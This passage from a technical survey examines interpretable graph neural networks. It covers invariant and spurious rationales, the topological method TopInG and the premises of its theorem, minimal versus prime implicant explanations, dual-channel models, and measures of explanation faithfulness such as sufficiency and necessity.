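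With GIN as the backbone, SGR reached 46.6% accuracy on Spurious-Motif at $b=0.9$, compared with 41.3% for DIR and 47.3% for GSAT, which doesn't swap anything. On the dataset with the added cycles, SGR reached 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for the best other method. SGR assumes that a network learns the spurious part of the graph before the true rationale, which could hold even where the base predicts better than the motif. If the network learns the true rationale first, though, SGR will remove the part it should keep.

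### Why pooled data cannot settle the matter

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) raise the main objection to this approach in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They study graphs with an invariant part and a spurious part, each of which matches a yes-or-no label with some probability. This probability varies between environments only for the spurious part.

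The first result shows that environment-generating methods such as DIR and GREA can remove the invariant part's correlation with the label while preserving the spurious part's. Suppose the invariant part matches the label in 75% of the graphs, while the spurious part matches in 90% in one environment and 80% in another, or 85% overall. The spurious part predicts better, so the extractor may well select it. If it does, the method combines each spurious part with invariant parts from random graphs and keeps the label that came with the spurious part. In the new graphs, the spurious part still matches the label 85% of the time, but the invariant part matches only 50% of the time.

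Other methods try to infer which environment each graph came from. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025), for example, sorts graphs into environments with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The second result of Chen and colleagues (2023) is an impossibility argument that applies to both inferred and generated environments. In this argument, each graph has two parts, A and B, and there are two possible worlds, each with two equally large data sources.

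| | A matches the label (source 1, source 2) | B matches the label (source 1, source 2) | A and B in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: A is invariant | 80%, 80% | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% |
| World 2: B is invariant | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |

Anyone who knows which source each graph came from can see that A is invariant in World 1 and B in World 2. But once the sources are pooled, both worlds have the same distribution of graphs and labels. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat both worlds alike, so it is wrong in at least one of them, even with more data or a better network.

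### The assumptions added in reply

Chen and colleagues (2023) respond with two assumptions. Variation sufficiency means that the relationship between any spurious part and the label differs between at least two training environments. Otherwise the spurious part would pass the test for invariance even if the environments were known. Variation consistency means that the same part is the stronger predictor in every environment. This rules out both worlds in the table, where B is stronger than A in one source and weaker in the other. They find this assumption realistic for molecules, because the way chemists collect data makes it unlikely that a functional group would predict the label better than a scaffold in one environment and worse in another.

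Their method, GALA, is meant to work whether the invariant or the spurious part is more strongly correlated with the label. It trains an ordinary GNN as an assistant and splits the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then looks for the parts that correct and incorrect graphs with the same label have most in common. Suppose the spurious part matches the label in 85% of graphs and the assistant relies on it alone. The spurious part then matches the label in all the correct graphs and none of the incorrect ones. The invariant part matches the label in 75% of each group, so it is the part the two groups share.

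The two assumptions do not guarantee this result. Suppose A matches the label in 80% of the pooled graphs and B in 90%. A could be invariant, while B matches the label in 95% of graphs from one source and 85% from the other. Or B could be invariant, while A matches in 85% and 75%. Both cases satisfy both assumptions, since B is always the stronger part, yet they produce identical pooled data. GALA's theorem avoids this problem by also requiring that the assistant's division separate the spurious parts of the two groups. If the assistant learns B, this condition holds in the first case but not in the second, and the pooled data can't be used to determine which case applies.

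GALA nevertheless did well in experiments. Chen and colleagues (2023) built four datasets with three labels and varied how strongly the invariant and spurious parts were correlated with the label. The table shows test accuracy in %, and the column headings give the two correlation strengths, with the invariant part first.

| Method | 0.8 vs 0.6 | 0.8 vs 0.7 | 0.8 vs 0.9 | 0.7 vs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
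| Extractor and classifier, ordinary training | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| CAL | 77.0 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

GREA does about as well as the same kind of network with ordinary training. This agrees with the calculation for DIR, in which swapping complements adds little when the invariant part is stronger and doesn't help when it is weaker. CIGA fails where its assumption doesn't hold. DisC does poorly even in the last two columns, where its assumption holds, and Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute this to DisC destroying too much of what the network has learned.

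GALA's success in all four columns suggests that it uses something besides the strength of the correlations. One part may be easier for the assistant to learn because of its size or shape, or the choice of settings may have helped. A dataset with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the reverse of the third column, would be a better test, because a method that uses only the correlations can't succeed on both.

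GALA's advantage over an ordinary GNN was smaller on real molecules, at 0.8 to 3.8 points across six drug-discovery datasets. On coloured handwritten digits, where the colour predicts the label better than the shape does, GALA reached 68.9%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training and 12.8% for GREA.

There still seem to be no direct tests of variation consistency on real graphs. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) continues this line of work and notes that maximising a subgraph's information about the label does not make it invariant. It describes GALA as assuming that the spurious part does not dominate in some subset of the training data.

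*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) examines how much the environments must vary, using linear models with normally distributed features rather than graphs. It proves that a criterion based on comparing environments can identify the invariant features only if no other set of the same size passes the comparison. When the environments are too alike, recovering those features is statistically impossible. For chemists, this means it is worth recording which laboratory or assay produced each measurement, but two laboratories with the same practices provide little more information than one.

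## When the true rationale differs from graph to graph

Even without spurious correlations, the true rationale can change from one graph to the next. Xin and colleagues call such rationales variform. In their example from drug design, the same biological activity can come from an aromatic ring such as benzene in one molecule, from a sulfonamide group (a sulfur atom bonded to two oxygens and a nitrogen) in another, and from a ring containing an atom other than carbon in a third. An extractor that has learned to select only one of these will miss the other two.

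### Size, pieces, shape and logic

In a graph with 24 edges, an extractor that keeps 25% of them can select exactly the six edges of a house motif. In a graph with 120 edges, it has to keep 30, and at least 24 of those are wrong. A ratio of 5% would keep six edges in the larger graph but only one in the smaller.

Rationales can also differ in their number of separate pieces. For example, the rationale might be one hydroxy group in one molecule and three hydroxy groups, far apart, in another. Rationales of the same size can also differ in shape, as a house and a six-node cycle do.

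The logic that connects the pieces is harder to handle. Suppose a graph has label 1 if it contains a house or a grid of 3 × 3 nodes, which has 12 edges. A graph with both has two minimal rationales, because either motif is enough for the label and no smaller part of either is. An extractor that looks for the fewest edges will always return the house. If the annotation marks both motifs, and the extractor gives the house edges a score of 1 and all others 0, the house edges score above the base graph's edges, but the grid edges tie with them. The explanation AUC is then only 67%, although the extractor has found a sufficient rationale.

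Under the rule "house and grid", the rationale of the same graph is all 18 edges. A picture that highlights both motifs fits either rule, so it can't tell a chemist whether one group would be enough. The difference lies in how the motifs interact. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, build their post-hoc explainer MAGE on interactions of this kind:

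$$\delta_{ij}f(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $T$ is a set of nodes, and $i$ and $j$ are two other nodes. The formula also works if $i$ is the whole house, $j$ the whole grid and $T$ the base. For "house and grid", a perfect classifier gives $1-0-0+0=1$. For "house or grid", it gives $1-1-1+0=-1$. A list of edge scores can't represent this sign. MAGE adds up interactions only within each connected group of nodes that it returns, so its output separates the motifs but doesn't show whether the rule is "and" or "or" either.

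Some labels depend on what a graph lacks. Under the rule "house and grid", a graph with only a house has label 0 because it has no grid, so no part of the graph can be singled out as the reason for its label.

### Experiments with houses and grids

Xin and colleagues tested these rules on artificial graphs. In BA-HouseAndGrid, a graph has label 1 if it contains both motifs and label 0 if it contains only one. In BA-HouseOrGrid, either motif is enough for label 1, and graphs with neither have label 0. Each motif occurs at most once per graph.

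They then built BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd, in which the number of motifs also varies. Half of the graphs have label 0. A graph with label 1 contains $i$ houses, $i$ grids, or $i$ of each, where $i$ is a whole number from 1 to $n$. Each of these $3n$ forms makes up $1/(6n)$ of the dataset. There are six forms when $n=2$ and twelve when $n=4$. The twelve range from one house, which has 6 edges, to four houses and four grids, which have 72 edges in total.

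The table shows explanation AUC (in %) with GIN as the backbone. It includes BA-HouseGrid, where each graph has only one motif, for comparison. TopInG is Xin and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | GSAT | GMT-lin | TopInG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-HouseGrid | 98.6 | 85.7 | 99.2 |
| BA-HouseAndGrid | 92.9 | 76.1 | 95.4 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid | 83.6 | 74.4 | 88.6 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd | 76.0 | – | 88.7 |

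Xin and colleagues report that the explanations of both older methods get much worse as $n$ grows further, while TopInG's stay about the same. GSAT probably declines because duplicate evidence lowers its scores here too. Under "house or grid", each motif matters less when the other is also present, and less still when a graph contains up to four motifs.

This account is incomplete, because with CIN++ as the backbone, GSAT scored 69.3% on BA-HouseOrGrid and 76.0% on the version with $n=2$, so adding forms did not lower its score. The second figure varied by seven points between runs.

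Poor explanations also didn't mean poor predictions. With GIN and $n=2$, GSAT classified 95.3% of the test graphs correctly and TopInG 91.4%.

The post-hoc method MAGE reached 99.9% on both BA-HouseAndGrid and BA-HouseOrGrid, well above TopInG with GIN, which shows that the graphs themselves are not the difficulty. MAGE searches for up to $m$ separate connected groups with at most $M$ nodes in total, which suits graphs with several compact motifs. PGExplainer, also post-hoc, scored 3.1% on BA-HouseOrGrid, far below chance, because it separated the motifs from the base almost perfectly but scored the base higher. Reversing its scores would give 96.9%, but a user without the true rationales would not know to do so.

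### Edge scores as an order of construction

Like GSAT, TopInG scores each edge, but it then builds the graph by adding edges from highest score to lowest. If the extractor works well, the rationale is complete before any other edge appears.

An edge with score $f(e)$ enters the subgraph at time $t=1-f(e)$. The resulting sequence of growing subgraphs is called a filtration. Persistent homology, a method from topology, records when connected components and cycles appear and disappear in the filtration.

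Suppose a graph has six nodes forming two triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, with an edge joining c to d. The triangle a–b–c is the true rationale. All six nodes are present from the start, as separate components.

| Score | Time | Edge added | Effect | Components left | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | a–b | merges two components | 5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | b–c | merges two components | 4 | 0 |
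| 0.85 | 0.15 | c–a | closes a cycle | 4 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | c–d | merges two components | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | d–e | merges two components | 2 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | e–f | merges two components | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | f–d | closes a cycle | 1 | 2 |

Each new edge either merges two components, ending one of them, or creates a cycle if its ends are already connected. Drawing the lifetime of each component and cycle as a bar gives a barcode. Six component bars begin at 0. Five of them end at 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the sixth never ends. The two cycle bars begin at 0.15 and 0.90 and never end, because adding edges can't break a cycle. No bar begins or ends between 0.15 and 0.70, and this gap separates the rationale from the rest.

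TopInG cuts the sequence in two, here at a score of 0.5, and computes a barcode for each part. The training objective rewards differences between the barcodes of rationales and those of complements.

### The topological discrepancy

The bottleneck distance measures how much two barcodes differ. A pairing matches bars from one barcode with bars from the other and may leave some unpaired. The mismatch of a pair is the difference between the two births or the two deaths, whichever is larger, and the mismatch of an unpaired bar is half its length. The bottleneck distance is the largest mismatch under the pairing that makes this largest mismatch as small as possible.

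In the example, with both cycle bars cut off at 1, the rationale's bar runs from 0.15 to 1 and the complement's from 0.90 to 1. Pairing them would give a mismatch of 0.75. Leaving both unpaired gives 0.425 for the long bar and 0.05 for the short one, so the distance is 0.425. If the scores had been 0.55 throughout the first triangle and 0.45 everywhere else, the bars would begin at 0.45 and 0.55 and the distance would be only 0.10. Increasing the distance therefore pushes the two parts' scores apart.

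The topological discrepancy extends this from single graphs to the whole dataset:

$$d_{\text{topo}}=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(P,Q)\sim\pi}\big[d_B(P,Q)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the barcode of a rationale, $Q$ is the barcode of a complement, $d_B$ is the bottleneck distance, and $\pi$ is a matching between the rationale barcodes and the complement barcodes. The discrepancy is the lowest average distance over all matchings. The rationales don't have to resemble one another, so they can include both houses and grids.

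The training loss subtracts the discrepancy, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01 in the main comparisons, from the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big]-\alpha\, d_{\text{topo}}$$

Searching over all matchings would take too long, so Xin and colleagues use a lower bound. Let $\psi$ be any function that turns a barcode into a number and changes by no more than the bottleneck distance between two barcodes. Then, for every matching,

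$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\psi(P)]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(Q)]\big|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[|\psi(P)-\psi(Q)|\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[d_B(P,Q)\big]$$

Computing the left side takes only two averages and no matching. Half the length of the longest bar is one such function. For the cycle bars in the example, it is 0.425 for the rationale and 0.05 for the complement. The difference of 0.375 is below the true distance of 0.425.

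TopInG learns eight functions and adds the two largest differences. Each function responds to bars near a learned centre and sums the responses over all bars. This makes the bound looser than it looks. If a hundred bars each shift slightly, the bottleneck distance reflects only one shift, while the sum can change a hundred times as much. How far the functions must be scaled down to keep the bound valid depends on how many bars the graphs have.

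The classifier receives these barcode summaries too, including the complement's, so TopInG's prediction doesn't come from the rationale alone.

### The two-cluster prior

A second penalty replaces GSAT's pull towards a single value $r$. It favours edge scores that are likely under a mixture of two bell curves with equal weight, centred on 0.25 and 0.75:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=-\sum_{e}\log P_{\text{prior}}\big(f(e)\big)+\gamma\left(r_1^{-2}+r_2^{-2}\right)$$

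The widths $r_1$ and $r_2$ are adjustable, and the last term stops them from shrinking to zero. As long as the widths are equal, an edge incurs the same penalty in either cluster, so the prior doesn't fix the size of the rationale. This is an advantage over a selection ratio when some graphs contain one house and others contain four.

Both widths start at 0.25, where the two curves overlap so much that their sum has a single flat peak at 0.5. The curves therefore pull the scores apart only once training has narrowed the curves or the discrepancy has begun to separate the scores.

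### What each part contributes

Xin and colleagues removed each part in turn. On BA-HouseGrid, they obtained the following results.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Explanation AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopInG | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| Without the discrepancy | 89.24 | 92.17 |
| Without the prior | 52.10 | 98.76 |

In the last row, accuracy is 52%, close to guessing between two labels, yet the explanations match the true rationale almost perfectly. BA-2Motifs gave a similar result, with 53% accuracy and an explanation AUC of 93%. A classifier this inaccurate can't be using the highlighted motifs to predict labels correctly. The discrepancy can probably identify houses, grids and cycles because their topology differs from the base, whether or not the classifier has learned to use them.

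On BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd with GIN, explanation AUC was 85.3% with the two-cluster prior alone, 87.9% with the discrepancy alone, and 88.7% with both, so either change alone brings most of the improvement over GSAT. The pattern was different on Benzene, where the prior alone reached 86.1%, the discrepancy alone 96.5%, and both together 98.2%.

TopInG also generalized to numbers of motifs that were not in its training data. After training with $n=4$, it reached 100% accuracy and 100% explanation AUC on test sets with $n=2$, 3, 5 and 6. The motifs were still houses and grids, so this experiment did not test new shapes.

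TopInG does less well on rationales with little topology. The NO₂ and NH₂ groups in Mutag have only two edges each and no cycles, and TopInG's explanation AUC there was 96.4%, compared with 99.4% for GSAT. When Xin and colleagues stopped tracking cycles, TopInG's AUC rose to 99.4%. That fix requires knowing in advance whether the rationales contain cycles, and no single setting would suit a dataset in which some do and others don't.

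### The uniqueness theorem, premise by premise

Xin and colleagues state that TopInG's loss has a unique minimum, at which every edge of the true rationale scores 1 and every other edge scores 0. They add that this guarantee holds for variform rationales because the theorem doesn't require rationales to be alike. The theorem has two explicit premises.

The theorem requires the rationale to be minimal, meaning that any smaller part of it loses information about the label. For graphs with label 1, "house and grid" meets this requirement. "House or grid" does not when both motifs are present, because removing either one leaves the label unchanged. A graph with two houses fails for the same reason. In BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd, only graphs with a single house or a single grid qualify, which is two of the $3n$ forms with label 1. The premise therefore holds for a third of these graphs when $n=2$ and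 a sixth when $n=4$, so the theorem can't explain why TopInG does well on this dataset.

The rationale must also have fewer edges than the complement. Toluene, a benzene ring with one extra carbon, has seven bonds excluding those to hydrogen, and six are in the ring. A molecule with one benzene ring needs at least 13 such bonds to meet this requirement.

The proof needs more than these two premises. Its first step is the claim that only selections containing the whole true rationale can minimise the classification loss. Minimality doesn't imply this, because it rules out fragments of the rationale but not a different subgraph that predicts the label equally well. The weight $\alpha$ must also be small enough that the model never gains by giving up accuracy for a larger discrepancy.

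The next step compares selections that do contain the rationale. The proof takes the distance between the component bars to be proportional to

$$|E_\epsilon|-|E_X|=|E|-2|E_X|$$

where $E_X$ is the set of selected edges and $E_\epsilon$ is the set of remaining ones. This is largest when the selection is smallest, which would make the true rationale the best choice. But the bottleneck distance is the largest single mismatch and not a count. With scores of 0 and 1, all the component bars within a part have the same length, and a hundred unpaired bars cost no more than one. Moving one more edge of the base into the rationale can leave the distance unchanged. The functions used in training do sum over bars, so the trained model may still favour small selections, but the theorem as stated doesn't follow.

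Even if the count were right, swapping the two parts would leave the distance unchanged. In the seven-edge example, selecting the first triangle gives a difference of $4-3=1$, while selecting the whole graph gives a larger difference of 7 in the other direction. The premise about edges rules out such a selection only if it applies to every selection the extractor might make, and no term in the loss enforces it.

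The symmetry matters most when the complement also predicts the label. If every motif in the training data came with its own base, neither the classification loss nor the discrepancy could distinguish the motif from the base. Only the assumption that the rationale is the smaller part would favour the motif. This assumption happens to be correct in Spurious-Motif, where the bases are larger, but if a small triangle accompanied every grid by accident, it would favour the triangle.

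### Minimal and prime implicant explanations

So far, the reason for the label has been some part of the graph, at least for label 1. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) study cases where it is not. They prove that several common training objectives lead an ideal model to select the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the whole graph, which they call a minimal explanation. They compare it with an older notion from logic, the prime implicant explanation, for which the prediction must stay the same whichever omitted parts of the graph are added back.

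For a classifier $g$ and a graph $G$, a subgraph $R$ is a minimal explanation if $g(R)=g(G)$ and no subgraph with that property is smaller. It is a prime implicant explanation if

$$g(R')=g(G)\quad\text{for every } R' \text{ with } R\subseteq R'\subseteq G$$

and no proper part of $R$ also satisfies this condition. The table applies both definitions to perfect classifiers.

| Rule and graph | Minimal explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
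|---|---|---|
| "There is an edge", on a triangle | any one edge | any one edge |
| "No node is isolated", on a triangle | any one edge | any two edges |
| "No node is isolated", on three nodes of which two are joined (the rule is false) | any one node | the isolated node |
| "House or grid", on a graph with one of each | the house | the house, or the grid |
| "More red than blue nodes", with six red and four blue | any one red node | any five red nodes |

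In the second row, a single edge on its own has no isolated node, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction, because the rule becomes false if the triangle's third node is added back without its edges. Two edges include all three nodes, so the rule stays true whatever else is added back.

For the first two rows, whenever both rules are true of a graph, their minimal explanations are the same, namely any one edge. Collecting minimal explanations from every such graph therefore could not show which of the two rules the model had learned. In the third row, either of the joined nodes is as good a minimal explanation as the isolated node a user would expect to see, because a joined node is also isolated once the rest of the graph is removed.

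Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a rule requires only that something exist in the graph, and the graph satisfies the rule, then every minimal explanation is also a prime implicant explanation. "Contains a house" is such a rule, because adding more of the graph can't remove a house that is already there. The rule can't require edges to be absent, since "two nodes are not joined" can become false when an edge is added back. The result covers most motif benchmarks and is the best theoretical argument for selecting a small subgraph.

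"House or grid" also belongs to this family, but the guarantee holds in only one direction. When a graph contains both, the grid is a prime implicant explanation but never a minimal one. The house alone is sufficient, but removing it leaves the prediction unchanged, so someone who wanted to change the label would need to know about both.

Prime implicant explanations are more informative but often impractical. For the rule "no node is isolated", an explanation for a graph with 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges. Finding or checking an explanation can require running the model on every subgraph. For the rule "more red than blue", five red nodes guarantee the prediction but don't show that the rule compares two counts.

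### A second channel for rules

The remedy that Azzolin and colleagues propose is to stop forcing such rules into subgraphs. Their dual-channel GNN combines two models:

$$g(G)=\text{aggr}\big(g_1(G),\,g_2(G)\big),\qquad g_2(G)=\sigma\Big(W\sum_{u\in G}x_u\Big)$$

The first channel, $g_1$, is an ordinary intrinsically interpretable GNN such as GSAT. The second is a linear model on the sum of all node features $x_u$. If the features mark colours, the sum counts the nodes of each colour, and the weights $W$ can be read as a rule about those counts. A small network, aggr, learns how much to use each channel.

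They tested the design on three artificial datasets. In RedBlueNodes, the model has to predict which colour is more frequent; in TopoFeature, whether a graph contains both a cycle and at least two red nodes; and in GOODMotif, which of three motifs is present. The table shows the accuracy (in %) of the version built on GSAT before and after they switched off one channel.

| Dataset | Channel the model relied on | Both channels | Linear channel only | Subgraph channel only |
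|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | linear | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | both | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| GOODMotif | subgraph | 93 | 34 | 93 |

GSAT alone reached 99% on RedBlueNodes, but most of its edge scores stayed near $r = 0.3$, and the edges it highlighted showed no pattern. In the dual-channel versions, the linear model's weights gave the correct comparison of red and blue. On TopoFeature, with SMGNN as the first channel, the learned threshold averaged 1.23 red nodes, which in whole nodes means at least two. The subgraph channel no longer had to account for the red nodes, and its scores picked out the cycle more sharply.

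Adding the second channel often helped on unfamiliar graphs as well. When TopoFeature's test graphs grew to 250 nodes, from at most 80 in training, it raised SMGNN's accuracy from 55% to 93%. On GOODMotif, where the second channel has nothing to contribute, adding it raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82% with one change of base graphs but lowered it from 62% to 43% with another.

On AIDS, a dataset of compounds labelled by their activity against HIV, the linear channel learned a simple rule based mostly on whether a molecule had more than about 13 atoms. Azzolin and colleagues had added a feature that let the model count atoms, and they penalised complicated solutions heavily. The single-channel models reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of only 68–70%, while the dual-channel models reached 99% in the runs where training selected the linear channel. Molecule size is an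 unlikely cause of activity against HIV, so the rule probably relies on a spurious correlation in the dataset. A highlighted subgraph would not have shown this rule, since every part of a molecule contributes equally to its size.

The linear channel can count only what the node features already mark. For a rule such as "more houses than grids", it can't count the houses because the node features don't mark them. A subgraph that highlights all the motifs doesn't show that the rule compares their counts.

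## Explanations that encode the answer without explaining it

A rationale can consist of nodes that had nothing to do with the model's decision. The extractor processes the whole graph before it selects any nodes, so it can infer the label itself and pass it to the classifier through its choice of nodes. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) call such a rationale a degenerate explanation because it encodes the predicted label but is unrelated to how the model reached it. Explanation AUC does little to detect this problem because it measures only plausibility. Tests of faithfulness change the graph and check whether the prediction changes too.

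### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is sufficient if changes to the complement leave the prediction as it was, and necessary if changes to the explanation alter it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, call an explanation strictly faithful if both statements hold for every possible change. Nobody can try every change, so practical measures try some and average the effect:

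$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\supseteq R}\big[d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\supseteq C}\big[d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, $R$ is the explanation, $C$ is the complement, and $d$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The altered graph $G'$ keeps the explanation intact in the first formula and the complement in the second. A faithful explanation has a small $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ and a large $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$.

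Enlarging an explanation can make it more sufficient simply because less of the graph is left to change. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, each converted to a score between 0 and 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.1 give a faithfulness of only 0.18.

The extractor has to run again on each altered graph. With hard selection, the classifier receives only the explanation, so if the selection stayed fixed, changing the rest of the graph could not affect the prediction, and every explanation would pass as sufficient.

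The main measures differ in what they change.

| Measure | Change to the graph | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | removes the whole complement | sufficiency |
| RFid− | removes random edges of the complement | sufficiency |
| Unf | sets the features in the complement to zero | sufficiency |
| Suf | swaps the complement for another graph's | sufficiency |
| Fid+ | removes the whole explanation | necessity |
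| RFid+ | removes random edges of the explanation | necessity |
| Nec | removes a fixed number of the explanation's edges | necessity |

Counterfactual fidelity, which replaces the scores and leaves the graph alone, does not fit either column neatly.

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) applied several measures of faithfulness to GNNs that combine an extractor with a classifier. They found limitations in both the models and the measures. In popular designs, the classifier seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to the model's own explanations.

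### Where the measures disagree or mislead

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that an explanation can get a perfect score on one measure of faithfulness and the worst possible score on another. The proof needs only one altered graph that contains the explanation but changes the prediction. The score can be perfect if the measure leaves out this graph, but it is the worst possible if the measure uses only this graph. A bank that certifies its explanations as faithful therefore has to disclose which alterations it tested.

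Their experiment on rankings is weaker evidence. On artificial graphs with motifs, a model called LECI beat GSAT 81 to 78 in sufficiency when the test included swapped complements, but GSAT beat LECI 84 to 82 when the test only removed edges. The standard deviations were between one and three points, so chance could explain the reversal.

A clearer fault is that Fid+ and RFid+ do not penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose a GNN with one round of message passing classifies the first node in a long chain, so only the first edge matters. One explanation contains just that edge, and another also contains nine irrelevant ones. Fid+ removes the whole explanation in both cases, so both get the same score. RFid+ removes each explanation edge with the same fixed probability, so the first edge is equally likely to be removed in both cases.

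Nec avoids this by removing a fixed number of edges. If it removes one, it always removes the relevant edge from the short explanation but does so only 10% of the time for the long one. The number must be based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. If it were 10% of each graph's edges, the score would depend on the size of the complement, since a two-edge explanation would lose one edge in a 10-edge graph and both in a 20-edge graph.

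Azzolin, Longa and colleagues confirmed the difference on GSAT by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Nec fell from 54 to 34, while RFid+ rose from 18 to 21.

Strict faithfulness can also be a useless goal. An injective GNN gives different graphs different representations, so any change to the graph affects the output at least slightly. The only strictly faithful explanation for a graph's label is then the whole graph, whatever the network has learned. A model with a separate extractor and classifier can avoid this problem because the classifier need not receive the whole graph.

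In practice, information about the complement often reaches the classifier. GSAT's soft scores let messages from the complement through, and its final readout combines all the nodes. When Azzolin, Longa and colleagues weighted the readout by the explanation scores in several models, faithfulness improved in 10 of the 15 cases where a small explanation made sense. Forcing irrelevant scores to exactly zero was riskier and cut GSAT's accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%.

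These leaks also affect methods that look for invariant rationales. Even if the extractor finds the invariant part exactly, the prediction still depends on the environment unless that part is strictly sufficient. Closing every leak into the classifier would not be enough, because a change in the complement can still make the extractor select a different subgraph.

### The red-blue example

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that isolates this last problem. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, joined at random, and the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, with no edges to anything. The following model classifies every graph correctly:

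$$e(G)=\begin{cases}\text{green node} & \text{if }\#\text{red}\ge\#\text{blue}\\ \text{violet node} & \text{if }\#\text{blue}>\#\text{red}\end{cases}\qquad g(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node}\\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node}\end{cases}$$

For a graph with six red and four blue nodes, the extractor counts the colours and highlights the green node. The classifier receives the green node and predicts 0. A user would conclude that green nodes are related to label 0, although every graph with label 1 also has the same green node. The explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes, which determine the label and which the model used.

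An explanation that highlights a spurious rationale, such as the tree in Spurious-Motif, may be faithful, because the tree does help predict the label in biased training data. The presence of a green node, by contrast, carries no information about the label. A model that relied on it could only guess, so an accurate model must have used something else.

The remedies for spurious correlations don't help, because there is no such correlation to remove. The green-violet code even passes the test for invariance, because a highlighted green node means label 0 in every environment as long as the extractor counts correctly.

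The information bottleneck does not rule out the code either. If the two labels are equally common, the choice between the green and violet nodes carries 1 bit about the label, even though the presence of the green node carries none. The mutual information $I(G_S;Y)$ includes this bit. The selected node carries only the same 1 bit about the graph, so the objective $I(G_S;Y)-\beta I(G_S;G)$ equals $1-\beta$, its highest possible value. A rationale containing all the red and blue nodes carries much more information about the graph, so it scores lower for any $\beta$ above zero.

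### Why the training loss accepts the code

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) proved that such a code can reach the optimal risk, meaning the lowest expected training loss over the whole data distribution, in GSAT, its successor LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem has these premises:

- The graph determines the label, with no noise.
- The extractor is hard. In SMGNN and CAL, its scores are 0 or 1, and in the other three they are $r$ or 1.
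- Every graph contains a set of nodes, one for each label, that the extractor can use as signals.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

For GSAT, the code classifies every graph correctly, so the classification loss is zero. Nodes with a score of $r$ add no penalty, and a node with a score of 1 adds $\log(1/r)$, or 0.36 nats when $r=0.7$. At least one node must have a score of 1, so highlighting a single green or violet node gives the smallest possible penalty. Highlighting ten red and blue nodes would add 3.6 nats. SMGNN penalises the sum of the scores, which has the same outcome.

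For GSAT, the last premise excludes a solution that could be cheaper still, the collapse of every score to $r$.

A second theorem replaces the single nodes with subgraphs, which need not occur in every graph. It assumes that each label has its own set of irrelevant subgraphs and that every graph contains at least one from the set for its label. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true rationale, highlighting them gives a risk at least as low as highlighting the true rationale. A preference for small explanations can therefore favour irrelevant subgraphs over the true rationale.

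Both theorems show that a degenerate solution exists, but not that training will find it. Highlighting one red node for label 0 and one blue node for label 1 usually gives a training loss no higher than the green-violet code does. A network that uses only ordinary message passing can't implement the code, because the green node has no edges. The node receives no information about the colours, so it gets the same score in every graph. The networks in the experiments could score it differently because each of their layers also sums over all the nodes in the graph. In a molecule, where every atom has bonds, ordinary message passing may be enough.

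### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Older measures miss the green-violet code because of how they change the graph. RFid− removes edges, which leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes unchanged. In the tests by Azzolin and colleagues (2026), Suf replaced the complement with one from a graph with the same label, so the same colour stayed in the majority. Fid− keeps only the explanation. When that is the green node alone, the graph has no red or blue nodes, so the model still predicts 0 and the explanation passes.

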